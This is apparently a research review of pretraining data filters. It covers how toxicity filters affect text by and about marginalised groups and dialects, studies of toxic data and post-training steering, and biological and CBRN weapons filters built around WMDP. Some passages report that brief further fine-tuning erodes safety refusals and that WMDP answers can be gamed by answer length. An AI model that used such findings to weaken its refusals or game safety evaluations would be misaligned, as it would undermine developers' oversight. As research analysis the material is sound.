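| Llama-Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

The audit's figures for the two trained filters don't support its conclusion that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often, particularly transgender people, women and Central Americans. The Dolma classifier flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than those about cisgender people, and sentences about women only slightly more often than those about men. HateBERT flagged almost nothing. The large gaps between groups come from the Shutterstock list and the three guardrails.

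A likely reason is that these systems have different targets. The Shutterstock list and the guardrails flag sexual content, whereas hate speech classifiers may ignore a sexual advertisement that contains no insults. If many of the sentences about transgender people came from pornographic sites, the list and the guardrails would flag them and the Dolma classifier would not. Reading each group's flagged sentences would test this.

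The audit used only sentences that some automated system had already flagged, so its figures are not removal rates for the web. This is why the Shutterstock list caught about half of the sentences, compared with 2 to 4 percent of mentions in Stranisci and Hardmeier's unselected text. Selecting sentences this way can even reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose automated systems, including a word list, flag 1 percent of all sentences about one group and 10 percent of those about a second. The list accounts for 80 percent of the flagged sentences about the first group and half of those about the second. Among flagged sentences, the list seems to affect the first group more, but in the whole corpus it removes 0.8 percent of the first group's sentences and 5 percent of the second's.

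The Central American figure is weak evidence about how filters treat Central Americans in general. The 99.3 percent is based on more than a handful of sentences, because the Hatebase rate of 0.2 percent implies at least 400. A single match in a smaller set would round to a higher rate. But the tables don't give the number of sentences or websites behind the rates. When one list flags nearly every sentence about a group and another flags almost none, the sentences are probably very alike, and a few websites with repetitive sexual advertisements could produce this pattern.

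Two annotators in the audit also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those that the filters flagged. The researchers picked the 500 sentences for disagreement between systems, which leaves out many of the clear cases where a filter is right, so the figure doesn't measure what share of all a filter's removals are mistakes. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.46.

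Some of the annotators' decisions depend on what a filter is for. They marked 22 sentences as worth keeping because they made sex workers visible, including an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad. A developer who wants to remove sexual advertising would consider it correct to remove that sentence. Other cases are errors under almost any definition. For example, the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about scraping rough skin from a wart to examine it, though the three other filters passed it. The annotators wanted to keep 76 sentences for practical information of this kind. Classifiers can therefore remove medical text too, but nobody has measured how much.

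### African American English

Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on African American English, which they call African American Language. They compared 235,490 web texts that a dialect model rated at least 80 percent likely to be in the dialect with the same number of texts that it rated at least 80 percent likely to be White-aligned English. Thirteen of the 16 filters scored the dialect texts less favourably on average.

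This result is mostly about quality filters, since only one of the 16 filters was a toxicity classifier. That one, Dolma's FastText classifier, was among the 13. Two of the three exceptions were trained to favour text like Wikipedia, which is surprising because Wikipedia is written largely in standard English.

The test also compared average scores, not removals. If a classifier gives dialect texts an average toxicity of 0.10 and other texts 0.05, a filter with a threshold of 0.8 may remove almost none of either. The difference in averages affects the corpus only if it puts more dialect texts over the threshold, and Deas and colleagues don't report how many crossed it. With so many texts on each side, even a very small difference would be statistically significant.

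The dialect labels are also unreliable. Three native speakers checked texts from C4 and found that the dialect model was less accurate when it was more confident.

| Dialect model's confidence | Texts in which readers found features of the dialect |
|---|---|
| 50–60% | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 30.9% |
| 90% or more | 23.0% |

Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms and names of musicians, such as Lil Wayne. The filter test used only texts labelled with at least 80 percent confidence. At that level, readers confirmed about 30 percent of the labels in C4. If the test texts were similar, most weren't in the dialect, and the filters may often have been penalising keyword lists, which would be reasonable for a quality filter. Checking the labels by hand before running the filters would show whether this was the case.

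Even among C4 texts with real features of the dialect, the native speakers thought 51 percent were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these seemed to be machine-written, and some were marketing posts that imitated the dialect. The speakers also judged 28.9 percent of the dialect texts left in C4 inappropriate for a language model to write, though they often disagreed about which. Many contained respelled or partly starred-out swear words that the list had missed. A classifier might catch more of these words, but it would also need to tell hostile uses from friendly ones, and annotators' labels are least reliable on that distinction.

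A second experiment avoided the labelling problem for speech by using transcripts of conversations with speakers of the dialect. It also used song lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations more favourably than the lyrics and tweets. The conversations contain the dialect's grammar, such as "he at home" for "he is at home", but probably less of the slang and swearing found in lyrics and tweets. This suggests many filters react more to vocabulary and genre than to grammar. The experiment had no matching conversations in White-aligned English, so it can't show whether the filters would score the two kinds of speech equally.

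## How does toxicity filtering change the model that is trained?

A filter can remove a lot of writing about a group without making the model worse for that group. Enough other text may remain, or the removed text may have been mostly abuse. The way to find out is to train models on different data and compare them.

Most of the comparisons use a measure called loss. For each token in a test text, researchers look up the probability that the model gave it when predicting from the tokens before it. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A high loss on a dialect means that the model predicts it badly. The model may well also handle the dialect badly in conversation, but that needs a separate test.

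### Detoxifying a finished model

Some of the early evidence about minority text is not about pretraining filters at all. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, started with GPT-2 medium, a finished model from OpenAI, and made it less toxic in four ways:

- training it further on comments labelled non-toxic
- using a toxicity classifier to adjust its internal activations as it wrote (a method called PPLM)
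- combining its predictions with those of a second, smaller model (GeDi)
- generating ten continuations and keeping the least toxic.

They tested the results on harmless tweets in African American English and on versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, which kept the content roughly constant. They also collected harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned a minority identity. Perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English before any detoxification, and nearly 400 times as high with GeDi at its strongest setting.

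Crowdworkers then compared the detoxified models' continuations with those of the original GPT-2. They found the detoxified ones less toxic, but often less fluent and further off topic, and the quality was lower for prompts in African American English. For staying on topic, they preferred GeDi half as often with those prompts as with White-aligned ones.

All four methods relied on labelled comments, and Xu and colleagues attribute the effect to biases in that data. Such biases can also make a pretraining filter misclassify text. But GPT-2 had already been trained on unfiltered text, and three of the four methods act on each word or passage as the model generates it, so these results don't show how large the effect of filtering pretraining data would be.

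### Training on filtered text

A few months later, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested this more directly in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after removing documents that Perspective scored above one of three thresholds. In the table, "toxic output" is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5.

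| Threshold | C4 documents kept | Toxic output, non-toxic prompts | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Loss on least toxic text | Loss on most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 87% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Toxic output fell at every step of filtering, but the strictest filter discarded 78 percent of the documents and left a model that predicted C4 only about as well as an unfiltered one less than a third its size. Leaving the training data unfiltered and using a classifier to choose among up to four continuations reduced toxic output more than the strictest filter did, bringing the two rates down to 5 and 31 percent.

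Toxicity filtering raised the model's loss more on some kinds of text than on others. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model had almost the same loss for women and men (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised it more for women. Among the ethnic groups tested, the loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than text about European Americans. On tweets, it rose more for African American English than for White-aligned English, and the unfiltered model's loss was already higher for African American English (5.53 against 4.77, or a perplexity of about 250 against 120).

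This is the best evidence that filtering training data can make a model worse at text by or about particular groups. The result for women is especially convincing because Wikipedia sentences about actresses presumably contain little abuse. The dialect result is less clear. Perspective rates tweets in African American English as toxic more often, and filtering raised the loss most on text that Perspective rates as toxic, so some of the gap may come from swear words.

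The thresholds were also unusually low. Only 0.6 percent of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more, so even the mildest of these filters removed about 25 times as many documents as a threshold of 0.5 would have. Welbl and colleagues didn't test a threshold that high, and it might have had little effect on any group. They also didn't train a model on a random 22 percent of C4, which would have shown how much of the damage came from training on less text.

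A small difference in loss isn't proof of a small harm, however. Suppose a program checks a model's output and lets through only one in 100 of its passages about actresses. Welbl and colleagues show that filtering output in this way raises the loss per token by at most

−ln(ε) / *n*,

where ε is the lowest share of passages that the program lets through and *n* is the length of a passage in tokens. For passages of 100 tokens, that is −ln(0.01) / 100, or less than 0.05. The system would almost never write about actresses, and the loss would hardly show it. Welbl and colleagues warn that training filters can hide harm in a similar way.

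Filtering may also have benefited speakers of African American English. When Welbl and colleagues gave the models tweets in the dialect to continue, human raters judged 11 percent of the unfiltered model's continuations toxic, compared with 2 percent for the most strictly filtered model. These figures are rough, since the raters saw only 100 continuations per model. Perspective still scored continuations of these tweets as toxic more often than continuations of White-aligned tweets, but the human raters found no clear difference. Of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30 percent contained the word "gay", and the raters thought most of the highest-scoring continuations from the heavily detoxified models were harmless. A developer who relied only on Perspective's scores could keep filtering to remove toxicity that was no longer there.

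### Recognising abuse and answering questions

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, used lighter filters and tested what the models could do. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 without its word-list filter, again filtering by Perspective score, and then fine-tuned each model on the test tasks. Models trained on more heavily filtered data produced less toxic output but were worse at recognising hate speech and other offensive text, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. On every dataset, the model best at recognising toxicity was one trained with an inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents.

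A loss of this kind could hurt minority groups even if the filter removed no text by or about them. Platforms use language models to moderate comments, and a model that misses abuse does not protect the people being abused.

Answers to ordinary questions got slightly worse too. The table shows the change in score compared with the model trained on all the data.

| Documents removed | Data kept | All question sets | Biomedical questions |
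|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −3.0 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −3.3 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −2.5 |
| Least toxic (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7 | +0.7 |

Longpre and colleagues note that the decline may just reflect the smaller amount of data. Their results with quality filters make it less likely that this explains the whole decline, because the harshest filter kept only 46 percent of C4 and still raised the average score by 0.7. But quality filters remove text that may be less useful to begin with, so these results can't replace a test that removes the same amount of text at random.

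Biomedical scores fall by about 3 points when the toxicity filter removes 5 percent of the data, then stay flat while it removes seven times as much again. If the filter were deleting a lot of useful medical text throughout, one would expect the scores to keep falling. Chance differences between training runs might explain this pattern.

The same threshold can remove very different shares of the data in different studies. A threshold of 0.5 removed 24 percent of the data here, while Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6 percent of C4 documents scored 0.5 or higher. The word list probably explains part of the difference, since it had already removed about a fifth of the text from the version of C4 they used. Toxic documents are also longer than average, so the two figures aren't directly comparable if one measures text and the other documents.

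Quality filtering had the side effect of increasing toxic output. Toxicity and low quality did not correspond closely. Books, for example, scored high for quality but had the most profane and sexual content of any source examined.

### Can toxic text make a model easier to control?

The results so far are for models that were only pretrained, or that were then fine-tuned for a narrow task. Chatbots also go through post-training, and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) argues that including some toxic text in pretraining makes post-training work better.

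Their explanation starts from the way a network stores concepts. Roughly speaking, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal activations. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as

entanglement of *i* = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. It is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it coincides with another. In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and its entanglement fell as they added examples of it. If toxicity behaves like the rare feature, a model trained on very clean text will store it mixed up with unrelated concepts, and suppressing it will damage those too.

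To test the idea on real text, the researchers trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 percent. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. These included steering, which shifts the model's activations away from the toxicity direction while it writes, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about 13 demographic groups.

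| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Before any treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, as the earlier studies would predict. After any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the clean model. Steering worked best when about 10 percent of the training data came from 4chan, and the benefit shrank above that share. Strong steering did more general damage to the 4chan model than to the clean one, raising its loss to 3.23 compared with 2.88, so the strong-steering result overstates the 4chan model's advantage. Weak steering gives a fairer comparison because the losses were nearly equal (2.65 and 2.63), and the 4chan model's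 toxicity was still less than half the clean model's.

This doesn't show that developers should stop filtering, because Li and colleagues added far more abuse than a web corpus normally contains. They tested nothing between 0 and 5 percent, the range in which developers usually have to decide whether to filter. The models with 4chan text also trained on more text overall. A control model trained with the same amount of harmless forum posts instead would show whether the abuse itself made the difference.

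Maini and colleagues found something similar when they measured the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. After safety training, all their models of 1.7 billion parameters refused nearly all such requests. They then trained the models a little further on school maths problems, which weakened the refusals. After this, the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests, and one pretrained only on text with the safest score complied with 43.8 percent. Rewriting unsafe text instead of only dropping it lowered the share to 33.6 percent. Adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1 percent, then adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0 percent, and marking unsafe passages with a special tag lowered it to about 8 percent.

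The rise from 38.8 to 43.8 percent is small, and Maini and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. The later improvements are much larger, which suggests that this kind of safety depends more on what a developer adds to the corpus than on what a filter removes.

Other research suggests the opposite. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which tokens in the training data contribute most to toxic behaviour and suppresses their influence during training. This reduced toxicity by up to ten times compared with an untreated model, and by up to three times compared with alternatives such as DPO. The result suggests that exposure to toxic text isn't essential for a well-behaved model.

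Nobody seems to have repeated Li and colleagues' experiment with a much larger model. Tice and colleagues consider their 2026 results in *Alignment Pretraining* consistent with Li and colleagues' findings, but they studied stories about misbehaving AI systems, not abusive language. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) examines the timing of safety data rather than how much toxic text to keep.

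Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *No Safe Dose*, though on image generators, a different kind of model. They trained the same generator on image collections that were between 0 and 9.6 percent unsafe. Across that range, the share of unsafe output rose from 16.6 to 26.4 percent with mostly adversarial prompts but stayed around 1 percent with ordinary ones. Filtering caused no systematic loss of image quality, but the quality measures were general and would probably miss, for example, worse pictures of breastfeeding or surgery. Further training on entirely safe images eroded the benefit of filtering, raising the fully filtered model's unsafe output from 16.6 to 25.3 percent, although it remained safer than the models trained on unsafe images. Unlike Li and colleagues, they found no amount of unsafe data that helped, but they did not try steering or DPO.

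### Has a filter made a chatbot worse for anyone?

Removing hateful text can help the groups it attacks. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, deleted every sentence that classifiers marked as toxic or hateful, 3.4 percent of a small corpus, and trained a model on the rest. This model was clearly less likely to prefer stereotyped sentences to anti-stereotyped ones, but did slightly worse on language tests. In a control that the larger studies lack, deleting as many harmless sentences lowered language test scores by the same amount but did not reduce stereotyping as much. The model was tiny and could not hold a conversation, so they could not test whether it served anyone better.

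Restoring harmless text that filters remove may also help. Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025), in *SLAyiNG*, collected 3,405 harmless sentences containing LGBTQ+ slang from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles. At a threshold of 0.5, the toxicity classifier used for Dolma would flag 7.8 percent of them. When they trained an existing model further on the collection, it showed less bias against every group in a test of bias against LGBTQ+ people.

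They also compared models trained on 25 corpora. Those that predicted the slang well tended to be more biased, though the correlation was weak (−0.34) and could be due to chance. Veloso and colleagues suspect that much of the web text containing this slang is hostile or written by outsiders. If so, a filter that removes both the hostile text and the community's own writing could make a model more or less biased, depending on how much of each it removes.

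No published study has shown that a particular pretraining filter makes a current large model less helpful to gay, transgender or Black users. The language models in these experiments had fewer than two billion parameters, and the researchers mostly measured loss, toxicity or stereotypes. None of them tested, for example, whether a transgender patient gets a less accurate answer about hormone treatment.

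Even if someone found such a gap in a commercial chatbot, the filter would be only one possible cause. Post-training also shapes what a chatbot will discuss. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues found in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) that guardrails often flag the same sentences as the Shutterstock list, so guardrails may block the same subjects again. To isolate the filter's effect, a developer would have to train one model with the filter, one without it, and one on a corpus with the same amount of text removed at random. The developer would then have to give all three the same post-training and have people from the affected groups judge the answers.

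## Which documents do filters against biological and chemical weapons remove?

A filter against biological weapons has to distinguish texts that would help an attacker from other texts on the same subject. Most people who write about dangerous viruses are trying to prevent or treat disease, and they use much the same vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues give the most detailed public account of what such a filter removes, including error rates on a test set and twelve of the removed documents. Their filter covers only biology. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic built filters against all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but their account includes no removed documents.

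### How the filter was built

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) as their source of examples of text to remove. WMDP is a public test of knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on six topics, including bioterrorism, dual-use virology and viral vectors, which are modified viruses that doctors use in gene therapy. WMDP's developers also supplied 24,453 research papers on these topics ("proxy" papers) and 66,360 papers on general biology.

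The filter's target is therefore the proxy knowledge. Even a perfectly accurate version would remove research on gene therapy, and the filter's own standard would count this as a dual-use loss, not an error. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a developer would need to define the boundary more carefully. They did not attempt this and instead aimed for low scores on WMDP-Bio.

The first stage of the filter is a blocklist. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to search 15,231 of the proxy papers for scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. They then asked it whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. Finally, they kept only the 6,178 terms for which at least 40 percent of occurrences in the labelled papers were in proxy papers.

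Many of these terms have no particular connection to weapons. A published random sample of 100 includes "elvitegravir" (an HIV drug), "microcephaly" (a condition in which a baby's head is unusually small), "immunosuppressive therapies" and "bioinformatics". Because general biology papers outnumbered proxy papers by more than three to one, a term could pass the 40 percent rule if it was only two to three times as common in proxy papers as in general ones. The researchers had told Llama to leave out words that the Covid pandemic had made common, such as "coronavirus", but the sample includes "coronaviruses".

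Any document with at least two listed terms is either removed at once or passed to the second stage. Requiring two terms spares more harmless text than a one-word rule like C4's, but long harmless documents are still more likely to be caught than short ones. Suppose one word in 5,000 in some harmless kind of writing is on the list, and the listed words occur independently. A 500-word page then has a 0.5 percent chance of containing at least two, and a 5,000-word article has a 26 percent chance.

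The second stage is a classifier, a small language model (ModernBERT-Large) that the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents. A classifier trained only on research papers might do badly on other kinds of writing, so they added two kinds of examples. A language model rewrote papers as lectures, exams and articles, and Llama 3.3 70B labelled about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged. The researchers instructed Llama to count borderline pages as containing the target, and to lean the same way on technical text about Covid.

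### Error rates on the test set

The researchers set aside 30,330 labelled documents for testing.

| Test documents | With the target | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 2,444 | 7,483 |
| Papers rewritten by a language model | 7,338 | 5,401 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama | 1,027 | 6,637 |
| Total | 10,809 | 19,521 |

On the papers and rewritten papers, the blocklist had a recall of 98 percent and a precision of 58 percent. With the web pages included, recall stayed at 98 percent and precision fell to 44 percent. The list's false-positive rate of about 69 percent follows from these figures:

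- documents with the target that the list flagged: 0.9821 × 10,809 ≈ 10,615
- all flagged documents: 10,615 / 0.4402 ≈ 24,115
- flagged documents without the target: 24,115 − 10,615 = 13,500
- false-positive rate: 13,500 / 19,521 ≈ 69 percent.

This rate is a poor guide to the web, because the list had already flagged every harmless web page in the sample, so each one was certain to count as a false positive. The same calculation without the web pages gives about 6,860 false positives among 12,884 harmless documents, or 53 percent. Including the web pages raises the number of false positives by almost exactly 6,637, the number of harmless web pages. So the fall in precision from 58 to 44 percent depends on how many of these pages the researchers chose to include, and doesn't show that the list works worse on web text.

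The recall figure has a similar weakness. All 1,027 web pages among the positive examples had also been flagged in advance for containing at least two listed terms, and the other positive examples were papers of the kind the list came from, or rewritten versions of them. A web page that explained something hazardous in plain language, with fewer than two listed terms, could not have entered the test, so the list's recall on the web is unknown.

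The 53 percent figure is more useful as an estimate of how the list treats ordinary biology. It is probably a little low, because the harmless papers included some on subjects such as economics, physics and law, which the list would rarely flag. WMDP's developers had also used keywords to keep sensitive topics out of the general biology papers. A developer who applied this list to a collection of biology papers would probably lose more than half of the harmless ones.

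### How much text the filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues filtered a web corpus of about 410 million documents for the main part of pretraining. They also filtered 89 million documents for a shorter final stage, in which half of the tokens came from research papers and other specialised text. The table gives the share that each version of the filter removed.

| Filter | Main corpus | Final-stage data |
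|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% (34.5 million) | 9.36% (8.3 million) |
| Blocklist, then classifier at threshold 0.0105 | not given | 4.96% (4.4 million) |
| Blocklist, then classifier at threshold 0.5 | 0.94% (3.9 million) | 2.02% (1.8 million) |

The blocklist removed a slightly larger share of this corpus than Shutterstock's list removed from C4. It also removed about nine documents for every one that the two-stage filter removed at a threshold of 0.5. This ratio roughly indicates over-removal, but it would be exact only if the classifier made no mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of either stage on the real corpora, because labelling enough documents would have been too difficult.

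Llama's labels give a similar figure. Llama labelled 74,865 of the flagged web pages and classed 8,538 of them, or 11 percent, as containing the targeted material. If those pages are typical, about 4 million of the 34.5 million removed documents contained it and about 30 million did not. The list's false-positive rate on the web would then be about 7.5 percent, far below its 69 percent on the test set. But the two estimates aren't independent, because the researchers trained the classifier partly on Llama's labels. Llama was also instructed to lean towards counting doubtful pages as hits, so the true share may be below 11 percent.

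O'Brien and colleagues write that they "erred on the side of over-filtering" to miss as little as possible. For both of their main filtered models, they used only the blocklist on the main corpus, and for one of them they also used the classifier on the final-stage data. Using the classifier on the main corpus as well takes little extra compute. It raises the compute for filtering from 0.61 percent to 0.83 percent of the compute for training.

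The classifier's threshold was also very low, at 0.0105. If the scores were accurate probabilities, the filter would remove a document whenever some part of it had more than about a 1 percent chance of containing the target. The researchers settled on a value that removed about 5 percent of the final-stage data, and didn't derive it from a judgement about how many harmless documents they would give up to catch a hazardous one.

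A blog post about the project concludes that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much, because the project's models kept most of their general abilities even though the filters removed a lot of harmless text. That argument depends on whether the project's tests could detect a loss of specialised medical knowledge.

### Twelve removed documents

O'Brien and colleagues printed two randomly chosen removed documents from each of six sources in the final-stage data. All twelve had gone through both filter stages, so each contained at least two listed terms and scored above the 0.0105 threshold. The last column of the table below sorts them by WMDP-Bio's six topics, interpreted fairly broadly.

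| Removed document | Source | Type of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Oil prices during the Omicron wave of Covid | Web | Wrong |
| A college basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid | Wikipedia | Wrong |
| How to protect .NET program code from being copied | Stack Exchange | Wrong |
| French translation exercises, including one on drought monitoring | FLAN | Wrong |
| Immune cells in the rejection of lung transplants | Web | Wrong |
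| Protein levels and the progression of prostate cancer | Camel | Wrong |
| Two cells mistaken for one in genetic sequencing | Stack Exchange | Wrong |
| Whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease | Research papers | Probably wrong |
| Small RNA molecules in the blood cells of hepatitis B patients | Research papers | Dual-use at most |
| Antibiotics that combine two ingredients | Wikipedia | Dual-use at most |
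| Making amoxicillin work against resistant bacteria | Camel | Dual-use at most |
| The world's deadliest viruses, with a summary | FLAN | Dual-use at most |

(FLAN is a collection of exercises for language models, and Camel is a set of science questions and answers.)

The first four are plainly mistakes. Covid probably explains two of them, since O'Brien and colleagues found that non-technical writing about the pandemic was a common source of false positives, both in web text and on Wikipedia. They suspect that the translation exercises confused the classifier because they had trained it only on English. The .NET question is harder to explain, since it has no apparent connection to biology. Perhaps some short abbreviations on the list also occur in computing, and the threshold was low enough for them to trigger the filter.

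The next three documents are about biology or medicine, but not about any of the six topics. Removing them is also a mistake, and it does more harm to a model that has to answer medical questions. The web has so many articles about oil prices that losing one hardly affects a model, but it has far fewer explanations of why lung transplants fail, so each removal takes away a larger share of what the model could have learned about the subject.

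Whether a filter removes documents about antibiotics by mistake depends on how its target is defined. O'Brien and colleagues thought that some of the removed Wikipedia articles probably did contain proxy knowledge, and they list drugs and antimicrobial resistance among the subjects of those articles. Someone who wanted to make a resistant bacterium might learn something from such an article, but doctors and patients are much more likely to read it.

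Under a narrower definition, all twelve would be wrong removals. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, divide biological questions into three groups. They had 15 specialists write 542 questions to test when models refuse. The most dangerous group, which includes detailed help with obtaining high-risk pathogens, is the only one they would exclude from training data. The middle group covers dual-use research, such as detailed methods for engineering viruses, which they would make available to verified scientists through models with controlled access. They say a model should never refuse to discuss the rest, which includes general or commonly known information about dangerous subjects.

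None of the twelve documents belongs in the most dangerous group. The article on deadly viruses comes closest to a sensitive subject, but it contains general information of the kind that Marshall and colleagues want models to provide. They classified questions rather than documents, and a long paper can contain material from all three groups, so applying their scheme to a corpus would take further work. Still, their scheme suggests that when a filter like this one removes dual-use material, it is mostly because the filter's target is broad.

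The twelve documents can't be used to estimate the filter's precision, because they include two from each source, while the great majority of removed documents came from research papers and the general web. The removed research papers were often about biomedicine, public health and virology, so hard cases probably outnumber absurd ones like the basketball tournament among them. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, supplied few of the removed documents, but most of its removals looked like mistakes. The blocklist and the two-stage filter also disagreed most on documents from Stack Exchange.

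The examples may also make the classifier look worse than it would be at a normal threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would have cut the removals from the final-stage data by more than half, and some of these twelve documents might have stayed. The blocklist alone would have removed all twelve and millions more documents. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their filters "likely have high false-positive rates" and expect that better ones are feasible. As a precaution, they did not release the removed documents, so nobody outside the project can draw a larger sample.

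### Anthropic's six classifiers

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of scoring documents for harmful CBRN content. Two use a "constitution", a written description of what counts as harmful.

| Method | How it scores a document |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model, trained on labelled examples, judges the text |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, reads the constitution and judges the text |
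| Fine-tuned holdout loss | Compares the perplexity of an ordinary model with that of one trained on harmful CBRN text |
| Prompted holdout loss | Makes the same comparison, but with a model that has harmful examples in its prompt |
| FastText | A very small classifier looks at words and pairs of words |
| Named entities | A program measures how densely listed CBRN names occur |

The two holdout methods compare a model trained on weapons text with an ordinary model. If the specialised model predicts a document much better, the document probably resembles the harmful examples. The named-entity method is effectively a blocklist.

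The prompted classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 of 0.96, and the fine-tuned one reached 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a whole pretraining corpus would have taken too much compute, so Chen and colleagues used the fine-tuned classifier for that. They did not test the named-entity method in this way because it covers only some kinds of harm.

These scores come from documents that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote. The harmless ones answer ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The harmful ones answer questions from WMDP and were written by a version of the model without the usual refusals. The test therefore measures how well a classifier can tell two sets of machine-written science answers apart. It included no news reports, patient leaflets, programming questions, or papers with a few sensitive sentences among pages of ordinary virology.

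A classifier with a high F1 score can still wrongly remove many documents when the target is rare. If the fine-tuned classifier had 94 percent precision and recall on a balanced test set, and the same error rates on a corpus where 1 percent of documents contained the target, only about 14 percent of its removals would be correct. The actual share could be much higher, because most web pages have nothing to do with science and should be easier to recognize as harmless than chemistry answers.

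Chen and colleagues also read samples of the flagged pretraining data and found that the samples matched the information they wanted to remove. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because the documents were real. But they don't report how many documents they read, how they chose them or who judged them. If they read ten random documents and all were correctly flagged, the precision could still plausibly be as low as 74 percent, using a one-sided 95 percent confidence limit. With 300 correctly flagged documents and no mistakes, the limit would be 99 percent. If they read only the highest-scoring documents, they would have learned little about those just above the threshold, where mistakes are most likely.

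Chen and colleagues then tried three filters on real pretraining data. The first used the fine-tuned classifier alone, and the second removed a document if either that classifier or the named-entity list flagged it. These two worked about equally well, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents with the listed names. Only the third filter, which used the prompted classifier as a second check, failed to reduce the model's knowledge of weapons-related subjects. Besides the gap between synthetic and real documents, one reason they suggest is that a prompt can't easily capture what makes a text harmful. A second check also leaves more text in the corpus, so some weakening was to be expected.

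Chen and colleagues chose the fine-tuned classifier alone as their final filter, with a threshold of 0.939. This is much higher than the 0.0105 that O'Brien and colleagues used, but it doesn't show that the filter removes less text, because scores from different classifiers may be on different scales. The share of documents removed would allow a better comparison, but Chen and colleagues don't report it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that model developers often omit this figure.

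When researchers made the Anthropic filter too aggressive, the main side effect was lower scores on ordinary chemistry and biology questions. This suggests, indirectly, that the extra documents it removed by mistake were largely scientific. For chemistry, the most concrete examples of mistakes are still the safety sheets that Minder and colleagues found among a general safety classifier's false alarms.

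## After weapons filtering, what hazardous and what legitimate knowledge is the model missing?

A filtered model can still learn the facts in a removed document if other pages repeat them. To find out what the model lacks, researchers have to ask it and a model trained on unfiltered text the same questions. O'Brien and colleagues did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models and reported a large fall in hazardous proxy knowledge with "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities". The evidence for the fall is good. The tests they ran showed no degradation in unrelated capabilities, but would probably have missed a loss of specialised medical knowledge.

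### What WMDP-Bio measures

Each WMDP-Bio question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25 percent. One question asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. A gene therapist would need to know that, so a lower score on this test partly reflects a loss of legitimate knowledge.

The test is also easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models only the options, without the questions, the models still scored between 50 and 55 percent. The researchers therefore used two stricter versions:

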